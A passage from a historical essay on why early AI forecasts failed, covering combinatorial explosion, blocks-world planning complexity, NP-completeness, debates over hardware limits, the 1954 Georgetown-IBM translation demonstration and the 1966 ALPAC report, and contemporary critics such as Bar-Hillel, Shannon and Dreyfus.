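| Chess, alpha-beta with perfect ordering | 2,449 | 85,749 | 3.9 |

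Better heuristics also make faster hardware more valuable, as the last column shows. Growth is still exponential in every row, though. It stops being exponential only when the effective branching factor falls to 1, which means the program never has to try more than one option at each step. McCarthy later remarked, in a passage on the same wiki page, that chess programs rely on the game's limited effective branching. Success at chess was therefore weak evidence about problems with more options at each step.

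Newell, Shaw and Simon examined this trade-off in their 1958 paper on chess and the problem of complexity. They compared three programs. The Los Alamos program tried every move on its small board, Bernstein's tried seven, and their own chose moves that served particular goals, such as protecting the king. Dreyfus quotes their verdict that all three played at about the same mediocre level and used about the same computing time, so selective search had not yet made programs play better.

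### Counting blocks

The number of ways to arrange toy blocks in towers grows faster than exponentially with the number of blocks. Three labelled blocks can be arranged on a table in 13 ways, ignoring where the towers stand. Six are single towers, six have a tower of two with one block beside it, and one has all three blocks on the table. OEIS's *Number of "sets of lists"*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives 501 arrangements for five blocks, 58,941,091 for ten and about 328 billion billion for twenty. A new block can go on the table or into any position in any existing tower, so each added block has more places to go than the last.

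A child can still solve any of these puzzles by taking every tower apart, putting all the blocks on the table, and building the required towers from the bottom up. This takes at most two moves per block, so 20 blocks need no more than 40 moves, and the child never has to consider the other arrangements. A problem with many possible arrangements can therefore be easy if there is a reliable rule for reaching the solution.

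The puzzle becomes hard when the plan must be as short as possible. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, traced the difficulty to what they called deadlocks. Suppose A stands on C and D stands on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Neither A nor D can go straight to its place, because the other is in the way, so one of them has to go to the table first, which adds a move. Either block will do if this is the only deadlock, but when many deadlocks overlap, moving one well-chosen block may clear several. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the fewest blocks that clear them all.

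Gupta and Nau had asked several prominent planning researchers about a version of the blocks world in which the goal specifies every block's position. The researchers disagreed about whether finding the shortest plan was easy or hard, and both sides thought the answer was obvious. This was more than twenty years after SHRDLU, and the blocks world was perhaps the most familiar example in the field.

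Small changes to the rules can also change the kind of difficulty. Gupta and Nau showed that if the table has limited room and the blocks differ in size, even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, ten discs need 1,023 moves and twenty need more than a million. A simple rule gives every move, so no search is needed, and a faster machine would help only by carrying out the moves more quickly.

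SHRDLU only had to find a plan that worked, and adding blocks to the table would not have made that search hard. Combinatorial explosion therefore does not explain well why nobody extended the program to ordinary life. The missing knowledge described earlier explains it better.

### What the literature already contained

Minsky wrote in his 1961 survey that a complete search of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices, and a complete search of chess about 10¹²⁰. He concluded that the chess search would take impossibly long even if every particle in the galaxy were part of one parallel computer.

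Minsky also considered hill-climbing, in which a program makes small changes to a solution and keeps the ones that improve it. The effort of finding a good direction grows only in proportion to the number of things the program can adjust. But the method works only when small changes make the solution detectably better or worse. Minsky wrote that on hard problems, most small changes make no difference and a few make a very large one, so the program has little to guide it, as if it were searching flat ground for a cliff. He called this the "Mesa Phenomenon".

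Minsky put more hope in planning, by which he meant replacing the original search with a much smaller one. For example, a 20-step problem with ten options at each step has 10²⁰ possible sequences. If someone can name four situations that the solution must pass through, the problem splits into five searches of four steps each, with 50,000 sequences in total. The hard part is finding those four situations, and in the programs of the time a person usually had to supply the knowledge for it.

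A few years later, in an MIT progress report, Minsky wrote that AI was limited only by the machines and the amount of qualified effort it received. He left out a condition from his own survey, that heuristics would have to keep shrinking the search as problems grew. The early programs had met that condition only on small problems, and the survey had explained well why they might not meet it on larger ones.

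### Resolution and NP-completeness

Theorem proving soon provided a harder test. In 1965 the logician J. Alan Robinson published resolution, a method that can in principle prove any theorem of standard logic with a single rule. Given "it is raining or the sprinkler is on" and "it is not raining or the road is wet", the rule removes the two contradictory claims about rain and yields "the sprinkler is on or the road is wet". To prove a statement, a program assumes the statement is false and keeps applying the rule until it reaches a contradiction.

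The rule appealed to researchers partly because it is simple enough for a computer to apply very quickly. But a hundred statements make 4,950 pairs, and each successful combination adds a statement that may combine with all the others. Most of the statements a program derives this way are true but useless. Researchers devised strategies for choosing which pairs to try, such as requiring each deduction to trace back to the statement in question. These strategies helped but did not eliminate the growth, and by the end of the decade some researchers had lost patience. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, in which Minsky and Papert defended microworlds, includes a section on why the laboratory was studying knowledge and learning instead of theorem proving or searching trees.

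In 1971 Stephen Cook, at the University of Toronto, published the theory that accounts for much of this difficulty. He studied satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the letters in a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can each be made true or false so that the whole formula is true. A formula with *n* letters has 2ⁿ possible combinations, although anyone can check a proposed answer in moments. Cook proved that every problem whose answers are quick to check can be translated into this one. Here "quick" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*³. For a problem of size 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

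The next year Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems are equivalent to satisfiability in this sense. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Problems in this group are called NP-complete, and any problem at least as hard as these is called NP-hard. One of Karp's 21 problems is to find the fewest arrows to remove from a diagram so that no loops remain. Gupta and Nau used it to prove that finding the shortest plan for rearranging blocks is NP-hard.

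No one has proved that fast methods for these problems do not exist, but the results changed how researchers could interpret a slow program. In 1965 a researcher could reasonably suppose that the next heuristic would fix it. After 1972 the same researcher might be able to show that a fast heuristic that always worked would also solve scheduling, routing and hundreds of other problems for which no one had found a fast method. The theory of NP-completeness appeared too late to inform the forecasts of 1957 to 1970, but the forecasters can fairly be blamed for neglecting exponential growth, which Minsky had explained to them.

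### Worst cases and ordinary ones

In 1973 the Lighthill report made combinatorial explosion a central part of its case against AI. Combinatorial explosion and NP-completeness together do not prove that symbolic AI had to fail, though later histories often treat them as proof. NP-completeness concerns the hardest examples of a problem as it grows, and the examples people care about may be much easier.

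Minsky had noticed this too, in a note to his survey. Shannon had shown that an average switching circuit with *n* inputs needs about 2ⁿ contacts, which ought to make large machines impossible. Minsky explained that engineers could build them anyway because interesting machines are not average, since people assemble them from parts that have already proved useful.

Finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard, but the program in Slaney and Thiébaux's *Blocks World* copes well with up to about 150 blocks. Programs that accept slightly longer plans can handle far more. In Slaney and Thiébaux's *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, such programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second. Their plans could be twice as long as the shortest in the worst case, but on average they were much closer to the shortest. Satisfiability has also become a practical tool, and engineers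 who check chip designs routinely solve formulas with many thousands of variables.

The structure of a problem can matter more than its size. In constraint satisfaction, a program must choose values that obey a list of restrictions. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* describes a sharp change in the difficulty of these problems as the number of restrictions rises. A method can avoid fully exponential growth when there are few enough restrictions, but if a widely held conjecture about satisfiability is right, no method can do so past a certain point. Bäckström, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *The Complexity of Planning Revisited*, returned to the classic worst-case results for planning to ask which features of a planning problem make it hard.

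The amount of search a general method needs can also grow explosively on an easy problem. Lipovetzky, who works on planning algorithms, gives the example of *n* blocks on a table that must be stacked into one tower in a given order. A person sees at once which block goes next, but general planning programs still search extensively before they find the answer.

Helmert and Röger, in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, proved something stronger about A*, a standard search method that dates from 1968 and the Shakey project. On several common test problems, including some that special-purpose methods solve quickly, A* must explore exponentially many situations even when its estimate of the remaining distance is almost perfect. For example, thirty independent errands can be done in any order, so there are more than a billion combinations of finished and unfinished errands, and nearly all of them lie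 on some shortest route. A slightly inaccurate estimate does not let the program rule them out. The workshop version of *How Good is Almost Perfect?* calls refining the estimate further "basically fruitless" and advises researchers to look for ways to recognise such symmetries instead.

This result is closer to what went wrong in the 1960s than NP-completeness is. The optimists relied on one general method and expected to keep improving its heuristics. That approach can fail on problems that a specialised method solves easily, as in 1958, when Wang's logic program outdid the Logic Theorist.

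### Were the machines just too small?

Perhaps the ideas were sound, but the computers weren't powerful enough for so much search. Moravec (1976) argued this in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* while he was a student of McCarthy's at Stanford. He compared AI to early aviation, writing that designers with weak engines had to get everything right, but "with enough power anything will fly".

About a million fibres connect the eye to the brain, so for his estimate he treated each image as having a million points. He judged that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations to each image, such as detecting edges, and handles ten images a second. That makes 10,000 operations a second on whole images. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to do one such operation. It was about 1.6 million times too slow, or roughly 100,000 times if a clever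 program could skip most of the work.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computer power, and he called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false". He argued that if only speed was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate vision in slow motion. By Moravec's own figures, the PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, just under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

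This is a strong objection, and it shows that nobody in 1976 had a vision program that needed only a faster computer. But it doesn't refute Moravec's argument, because he also claimed that researchers find good methods by trying many and comparing them, which they can't do when each picture takes two days. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include a million times more computing power.

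Later events favoured Moravec on vision and robots. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about one million instructions a second for decades. When that figure rose a hundredfold in the 1990s, robots began to do things such as driving long distances at speed. He also wrote, in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, that carefully handcrafted programs do best at the older speed, but programs that learn do better at a hundred times that speed, so a fair comparison of methods in 1965 could have picked the wrong long-term winner.

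Hans Moravec's own forecasts were less successful. In 1976 he thought technology could close the gap within a decade. His estimate of the computing power needed to match the whole brain rose from one trillion operations a second in the 1970s to 100 trillion in the 1990s. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he also conceded that existing hardware might plausibly be enough for reasoning, but he called the same idea "preposterous for sensing".

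A 1960s observer could have known some of this. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, wrote that many people in AI's early days worried that their machines were too small. He thought people later swept this worry "under the rug", partly from wishful thinking and partly because admitting it might cost them funding. This is one frustrated student's view of other people's motives. But if weak hardware was the obstacle, it made the forecasts less likely to come true on time, so it was a warning sign rather than an excuse.

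### Which methods would have scaled

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, draws a general rule from this history. He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, that this helps for a while before progress stalls, and that general methods able to use more computation eventually work better. He names two such methods, search and learning, and gives examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

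Chess is a good example of exponential growth in search. Exponential growth in hardware speed roughly cancels it, so each doubling of speed adds the same small fraction of a half-move to how far ahead a program can look. In March 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer that, by Moravec's account, was about 20 times as fast as the ones earlier chess programs had used. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds fairly regular progress from 1951 until Deep Blue's victory in 1997. The 1957 forecast had the right method but badly underestimated how much computation that method needed.

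Even in chess, progress came from better software as well as faster machines. *Measuring hardware overhang* sets out to test Sutton's claim by running modern chess software on old computers. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, estimates that the better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, by hippke, reports the reverse experiment, in which an old program gained less and less from each further increase in speed.

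Sutton's rule also has exceptions in the 1960s record. SIN beat SAINT by using more mathematics and less search, and facts about integration do not go out of date when computers improve. The rule also does not predict when search and learning will succeed. Someone who accepted it in 1967 would have been right to back them, but would have had no reason to expect success within a generation.

The rule separates the programs of the time fairly clearly. Game search would have scaled, and it did. So would Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted how it scored positions by playing against itself. That approach later became central to computer Go. Theorem provers that built on resolution needed both better strategies and faster machines, and in 1996 one of them settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s. Neural networks were also the kind of program that scales, but in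 the 1960s nobody had a practical way to train networks with several layers, so faster machines alone would have done little for them.

GPS, STUDENT and SHRDLU would have produced the same answers sooner on a faster computer. They were limited by the knowledge that people wrote in by hand, and faster hardware didn't speed up that work. Researchers could have found this out without new hardware by letting a program that normally runs for a minute run for 17 hours, which is equivalent to using a machine a thousand times faster, as long as the program doesn't run out of memory. A chess program would have used the extra time to look further ahead, but STUDENT would have finished in the first minute and still misread "times".

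## Machine translation: from the 1954 demonstration to the ALPAC report

Machine translation had a practical use that programs for stacking simulated blocks did not, because American intelligence agencies needed Russian scientific papers in English. It therefore faced a test that few other programs of the period did. People had to do their jobs with the output, and human translators sold the same service at a known price. By the mid-1960s, researchers had measured how well readers understood machine translations, how much the translations cost and how long they took.

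### Six rules and 250 words

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations within seconds. The demonstration was the idea of Leon Dostert, who had set up the interpreting system for the Nuremberg trials and ran a language institute at Georgetown University. His colleague Paul Garvin worked out the grammar, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), a front-page story in the *New York Times*, reported that the vocabulary was only 250 words but that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number the device could store.

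The 250 entries were word stems and endings, and six rules combined them. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reconstructs how the program translated *ugla*, meaning "of angle". The dictionary listed the stem *ugl-* with two translations, "coal" and "angle", and a code that made the program check the ending. The ending *-a* selected "angle", whereas *-ya* would have selected "coal". The program translated the ending itself as "of", which another rule moved in front of the noun. The program could choose correctly without any information about coal or angles, because the two Russian words take different endings.

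Garvin kept harder choices out of the sample. No entry had more than two translations, and the rules looked only at neighbouring items. He stored "is determined" as a single entry, so the program never had to analyse the verb. None of the sentences contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. Most of the 60 or so were statements about chemistry, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal", and followed a few patterns. Reporters preferred livelier sentences, like "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", but Garvin had written dictionary entries and codes specially for those. Hutchins accepts that the program did translate. Its developers could have added more chemistry sentences of the same kind, but they had no way to extend it to general text.

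Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in important fields of several languages. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* records another of his estimates, that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That was 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules, and a single experiment with 250 entries gave him no basis for the ratio. Dostert did call the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. IBM's press release reported that the program needed two and a half times as many instructions as a simulation of a guided missile's flight, but few reporters repeated that figure.

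Evidence against the forecast came from Georgetown itself. In 1956 Dostert obtained government money for a full-scale project with more than twenty researchers. They studied the demonstration's coding for a few months and then abandoned it, and four groups started again with different methods. Hutchins notes that later critics of Georgetown often forgot this. Abandoning the coding was a clear sign, within three years of the demonstration, that the method would not scale, but an outsider would have had trouble learning of it.

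### "The box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had known the field from its beginnings. In June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation. In late 1958 he visited almost all the major American research groups. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) estimated that by the time of these visits the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on the subject full-time, at a cost of about three million dollars a year.

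He thought the field's early success had created the illusion that a working system was close. Researchers had solved many problems quickly, and an expert could often make sense of the output. But the solved problems were "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard.

Simple arithmetic strengthened the illusion that machine translation was almost solved. A twenty-word Russian sentence may have tens of thousands of possible translations, because many of its words have several meanings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three options each, only 3⁴, or 81, versions remain, and the job looks almost finished. Bar-Hillel called this mistake the "80% fallacy", a name he borrowed. The last fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the first four-fifths, and he thought some of it was impossible.

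His best-known example comes from *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the same survey. A boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this must be a playpen, because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. The story does not mention the size of anything, so a program cannot find the answer by examining more of the surrounding words, the method that the mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed in a 1949 memorandum that started much of the research. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" would correctly choose a writing pen in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it would wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen".

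For *Human Translateability Test*, Ellis (1959) read the sentence about the box to eight people without the rest of the story. They were puzzled too, and one asked whether "pen" meant a writing pen or a pig-pen. So people also need the context. Bar-Hillel claimed that the context is enough for a person, who can combine it with knowledge about boxes and pens, but not for a program.

When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they first suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people infer facts that nobody has written down. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. He knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences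 when a person would.

Bar-Hillel went too far when he said that no "imaginable" program could choose the right meaning of "pen", and machine translation did eventually become an everyday tool. But his more modest point, that nobody had a plan for supplying the knowledge that choice required, was enough to judge a forecast of three to five years. He also admitted that he did not know how often sentences requiring such knowledge occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. His argument therefore showed that a person would have to check the output, which could still be useful.

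He was hopeful about post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's translation before anyone uses it. He thought commercial centres combining machines and post-editors had a serious chance of becoming practical within a few years. But he worried about a program that always produced smooth sentences and was right "95%" of the time, because readers would have few clues to where it had gone wrong.

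Government sponsors had already received this criticism in Bar-Hillel's *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), which he wrote for the US Office of Naval Research. Oettinger (1963), who had worked on machine translation at Harvard, broadly agreed and blamed overzealous promoters and wishful users for the belief in fully automatic translation.

### The sponsors' question

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on behalf of the foundation, the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). All three had funded machine translation research for about a decade. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. The other members included Oettinger and David Hays, both former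 machine translation researchers; the psychologist John Carroll; and Alan Perlis, a computer scientist from Newell and Simon's institution.

The National Academy of Sciences published the committee's findings as *Language and Machines* (1966). The committee decided that the government could justify funding machine translation research if the work was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or if it clearly promised to reduce costs soon, substantially improve performance or meet an operational need. Since the sponsors had mostly wanted practical results, the committee judged machine translation mainly by the second test.

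In the chapter *The Present State of Machine Translation*, the committee defined machine translation as producing useful text without human translation or editing. By that definition, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine or was close to doing so. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, it had to resort to post-editing. The post-edited translation took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more.

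The committee printed four systems' recent translations of the same Russian article on space biology. In one version, guinea pigs became "the maritime piglets". In another, cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words for cell and tissue can also mean cage and fabric. A third system often printed up to five alternatives, separated by slashes, for the reader to choose from.

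IBM researchers had counted the corrections that post-editors made to machine translations of four Russian articles. In three of the articles, which totaled about 4,100 words, the editors made 714 corrections, and about half involved words with several possible meanings. Choosing the right meaning was probably easier in many of these cases than in the pen example, but the count shows that ambiguity was a routine problem in scientific text.

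### Could people read it?

The most direct evidence came from the American Institutes for Research, where D. B. Orr and V. H. Small tested how well people read three translations of the same Russian documents. A human translator produced one. The other two, raw computer output and a post-edited version, came from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, which had been running a translation program daily since February 1964. The table compares each with the human translation.

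| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The committee did not say how many people took the test, or how Orr and Small distinguished accuracy from comprehension, so small differences like the 3% may mean little. But all twelve comparisons favoured the human translator. Post-editing recovered most of the lost accuracy and about half of the lost speed. In the earth sciences it hardly improved comprehension, which is surprising if an editor had fixed the main errors.

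Carroll ran a second experiment for the committee and described it much more fully than the first. He took four passages from a Russian book about machines and thought, chose 36 sentences at random from each, and collected six English translations, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen people who read scientific Russian well rated the 144 sentences for clarity on a nine-point scale. Nobody saw more than one translation of the same sentence. The raters then compared each translated sentence with the original, or a careful translation of it, and judged how much meaning had been lost.

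The students gave the human translations average clarity scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant the reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The clearer translations had also lost less meaning. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, so selected examples could have made the machines look as good as people. Carroll concluded that a reliable average requires a fairly large sample of sentences.

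### Post-editing, prices and delays

The Air Force facility combined machine translation with human editing, much as Bar-Hillel had recommended. To see whether this saved work, the committee asked 23 translators to translate an extract from a Russian book and post-edit a machine translation of another extract from the same book. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on each task. Eight found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, and most of the others saw no difference.

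The average combined very different results for fast and slow translators. The four fastest fell from about 16 words a minute when translating to about 10 when post-editing, while the four slowest rose from about 5 to 8.5. Chance would produce part of this pattern, because the committee sorted people by their speed on one short text. Even so, nothing in the results suggests that post-editing saved time overall.

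The committee relied largely on a study of the Air Force facility by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little for its prices. The appendix *Cost Estimates of Various Types of Translation* lists them, and *The Crucial Problems of Translation* discusses delays. The cheapest human translation came from the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work to part-time specialists at home.

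| Type of translation | Price per 1,000 Russian words | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | 15 days for 50 pages, 30 days for 100 |
| Air Force, outside contractors | $33 | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Air Force, machine with post-editing | $36, without overheads or equipment | 109 days, or 44 for urgent documents |
| Air Force, staff translators | $40, without overheads | Not reported |

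A contractor would take about 75 days to translate an average document of about 8,000 Russian words, about a month less than the machine system's 109 days. The computer translated about 7,600 words an hour, so it could finish the document in little more than an hour. The rest of the 109 days went on post-editing, preparing pages with figures and equations, and waiting between the many steps.

A faster computer would not have saved much money either. Computing accounted for only $3.21 of the $36, so even with free computing, the machine system would have cost about as much as the contractors and well more than the Joint Publications Research Service. Cutting the cost substantially would have required better machine translations that people had to correct less.

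The Air Force paid more and probably got slightly worse English. Six science editors and the owner of a translation agency ranked ten recent translations without knowing where they came from. They generally preferred those from the Joint Publications Research Service, but the sample was too small for the committee's own statistical test to rule out chance. Nearly everyone ranked an unedited rough draft by a human translator last.

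Raw output cost $7.63 per 1,000 words, $13.97 less than the Joint Publications Research Service charged, but Carroll's readers took about twice as long to read it. The committee put a reader's time at $10 an hour and estimated the extra time at just under five minutes per 1,000 words, which comes to 80 cents for each reader. At that rate, raw output saved money only if no more than 17 people read it. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations. If everyone who received a copy read all of it, the extra reading time would cost $140 per 1,000 words, ten times the saving.

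The committee also doubted that there was an unmet need for translation. The Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used some 300 of them in an average month. About 500 more people had registered with the government's employment office as looking for translation work. Government agencies spent roughly $13 million a year on all translation, and by 1965 they had spent a total of $19.8 million on machine translation and closely related research. Of that total, $11.9 million came from the Department of Defense, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million directly from the CIA.

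Even excellent machine translation could have saved the government only part of a fairly small translation bill, so this part of the case did not depend on whether the technology would work.

### What the critics said

In *ALPAC*, a retrospective on the report, Hutchins (1996) objects most strongly to the committee's narrow view. Its members considered only the needs of the US government and its scientists, mainly translation from Russian into English, and ignored business, industry and every other language pair. Americans had unusually little need for translation, since 76% of the papers in a survey of physics abstracts were already in English. A committee in Brussels or Tokyo could have accepted the same measurements and still found a good reason to continue. Hutchins thinks the report held back American work on other languages while Europe and Japan made progress.

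The committee also gave little weight to readers who could manage with a rough translation. Bar-Hillel had written that a rough translation was enough in very many situations. By the committee's own formula, raw output saved $13.17 per 1,000 words when only one person read it, such as a chemist deciding whether a paper was worth translating properly. The Georgetown group had installed working systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a European nuclear research centre in Italy. Soon after the report appeared, an Oak Ridge official said that 16 to 20 scientists there had regularly used unedited translations over the previous two years. They were satisfied, mainly because the machine was quicker than the human translators available to them, though it was no cheaper.

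The committee had a partial answer to this objection. In one experiment, interpreters who dictated a translation of United Nations minutes as they read finished in 9.7 hours, while a team that translated and reviewed the same text took 37.6 hours. The dictated translation was almost as good, and the committee concluded that people might be better than machines even at cheap, hasty work. But UN minutes are plain prose, and the committee conceded that dictation might not suit papers full of formulas and charts.

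Hutchins also finds the committee's evidence selective in places. Translators were evenly divided about post-editing, yet in the main text the committee quoted at length one physicist who had hated it. It did not mention that two of the four systems whose output it printed were still experimental. He thinks the $19.8 million figure is too high, because it includes linguistic research that few people counted as machine translation, a British group, several conferences and the committee's own expenses. Much of the Air Force's share probably went on computer equipment. He puts American spending on machine translation research at perhaps $12 million to $13 million, and agrees that the return was poor.

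These objections weaken the case for cutting off funds much more than the case against the forecasts. The three to five years Dostert had predicted were over by 1959. In 1966 the best systems still needed an editor, and readers did worse with the edited output than with human translations. Some people in the field remained just as hopeful. The director of the Georgetown project responded to the report by predicting freely usable machine translation within four or five years.

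### Selected text and miniature models

The committee printed eleven sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside translations from 1964. The 1954 sentences were easier to read. Hutchins calls this comparison a major flaw, since Garvin had designed the 1954 program for a fixed set of sentences, while the later systems had to translate whatever text they were given. He is right that the comparison doesn't measure ten years of progress, but it does show that the 1954 sentences were little guide to performance on ordinary text.

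The committee made the same point in a footnote, writing that several experiments had produced excellent translations of "simple or selected text" but that these had no practical significance and limited theoretical significance. The committee did not think the early researchers had been dishonest, and in a draft, the National Academy of Sciences' *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing*, it rejected one commentator's description of them as "charlatans and crooks".

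Officials at the academy feared that the report, read by itself, would lead the government to stop funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, so they asked Pierce for a separate statement. He recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the field at four or five centres. He said the work had to be fairly large because small experiments and "miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive in the past". He argued that researchers would meet the real problems only with a large enough grammar, dictionary and collection of texts.

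The committee wanted the government to support this research as science, whether or not it ever helped translators. It also favoured modest practical tools, such as computer-made glossaries of the technical terms in a text. In a small trial at a German military translation agency, translators with such a glossary made a third fewer errors than those without one, who needed on average 66% more time.

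Most American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years, despite the distinction between basic research and practical translation. Some of that funding had ended before the report; Georgetown, for example, had received none since 1963. A group at the University of Texas continued until 1975.

Pierce's warning about miniature models was in print by the end of 1966. Minsky published his one-generation forecast in 1967, and Winograd finished SHRDLU, another miniature model of language, around 1970.

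## What critics, surveys and the Lighthill report said at the time

In 1961, five years before his committee reported on machine translation, John Pierce argued publicly with AI's optimists in a panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes. Pierce, who admitted he was no expert on computers, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it assumed computers would stay as they were. Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long.

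Minsky knew far more about programming than Pierce did, but his bet had no date, so slow progress could never count against it. An outsider who wanted to know when machines would match people had to find experts willing to give a date, then decide which to believe.

### Shannon's doubts

Claude Shannon, an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, spoke on the same panel. A friend had once ranked computer scientists on a chart by how close they thought computers came to thinking, and had put Shannon slightly on the believers' side. Shannon agreed that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain, but said that someone would first have to describe the brain exactly, which nobody could do, and that the imitation would probably run very slowly.

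Shannon suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need a new type of computer. Each part of a computer then had a simple job, and one wrong connection usually caused errors. In the brain, a large share of the parts worked at once, and it seemed to keep working when many of them failed. Shannon imagined a computer in which only groups of components had jobs that anyone could describe. Modern neural networks have this property, though they run on digital chips.

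In 1963 he predicted remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. He expected little that was spectacular from simulated nerve cells in that time, because the largest simulations had a few thousand cells and he estimated the brain had ten billion. He thought that if machines ever became smarter than people, it would be far in the future.

Muehlhauser judges that Shannon's reputation was probably stronger than Simon's or Minsky's at the time, so a funder who consulted all three would have had good reason to doubt the early dates. He found no other AI scientist of the period who published similar doubts. This is weak evidence that other researchers accepted the early dates, because most wrote nothing about dates, and doubters had less reason than enthusiasts to write about them.

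Some early critics deserved little attention. In a 1961 book, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machine intelligence conflicts with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the limits of formal systems in mathematics. Muehlhauser replies that brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so machines might be too. Taube also seemed to argue that machines cannot learn, even though he admitted that some programs had learned to play checkers.

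### Dreyfus's case for stagnation

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, published the most substantial criticism of the period in a 1965 RAND paper. He had first presented the argument in an informal talk at RAND in August 1964. The paper reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In each field, he wrote, researchers quickly succeeded at easy tasks or did hard ones badly, and then progress slowed and disappointment set in.

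Dreyfus's evidence from chess, the General Problem Solver and translation was mostly sound for the years it covered. Pattern recognition fitted his argument less well because, as he wrote, that field had no simple early successes. Programs could learn to recognise hand-printed letters of different sizes, but in nearly all of them a person had chosen the features to look for. He quoted two researchers who could "barely guess" how to remove this restriction, though he knew of one program that had partly done so.

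He also collected forecasts about machines that read print. In 1957 one researcher expected that a device that could read a whole page at a glance was about two years away. In 1959 Bar-Hillel reported that the best estimates put a reliable and versatile reader five years away. By 1963 Oettinger thought that, for the foreseeable future, such machines would handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typewritten pages. An outsider could easily have kept this record, and it was a warning sign because the expected date had moved further away as researchers learned more.

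Two prominent researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. The comparison settles nothing by itself, because a man climbing a tree and an engineer testing a small rocket may reach the same height, but the rocket method can go much further. To show that AI was like climbing a tree, Dreyfus needed to explain what its methods could never do.

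He based that account on how people think. In one of Simon's own records of a chess player thinking aloud, the player first notices that a rook is undefended and only then works through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", and argued that programs could only count out. He asked why, if the player had found the rook by a fast unconscious search, that search didn't go on to find the best move.

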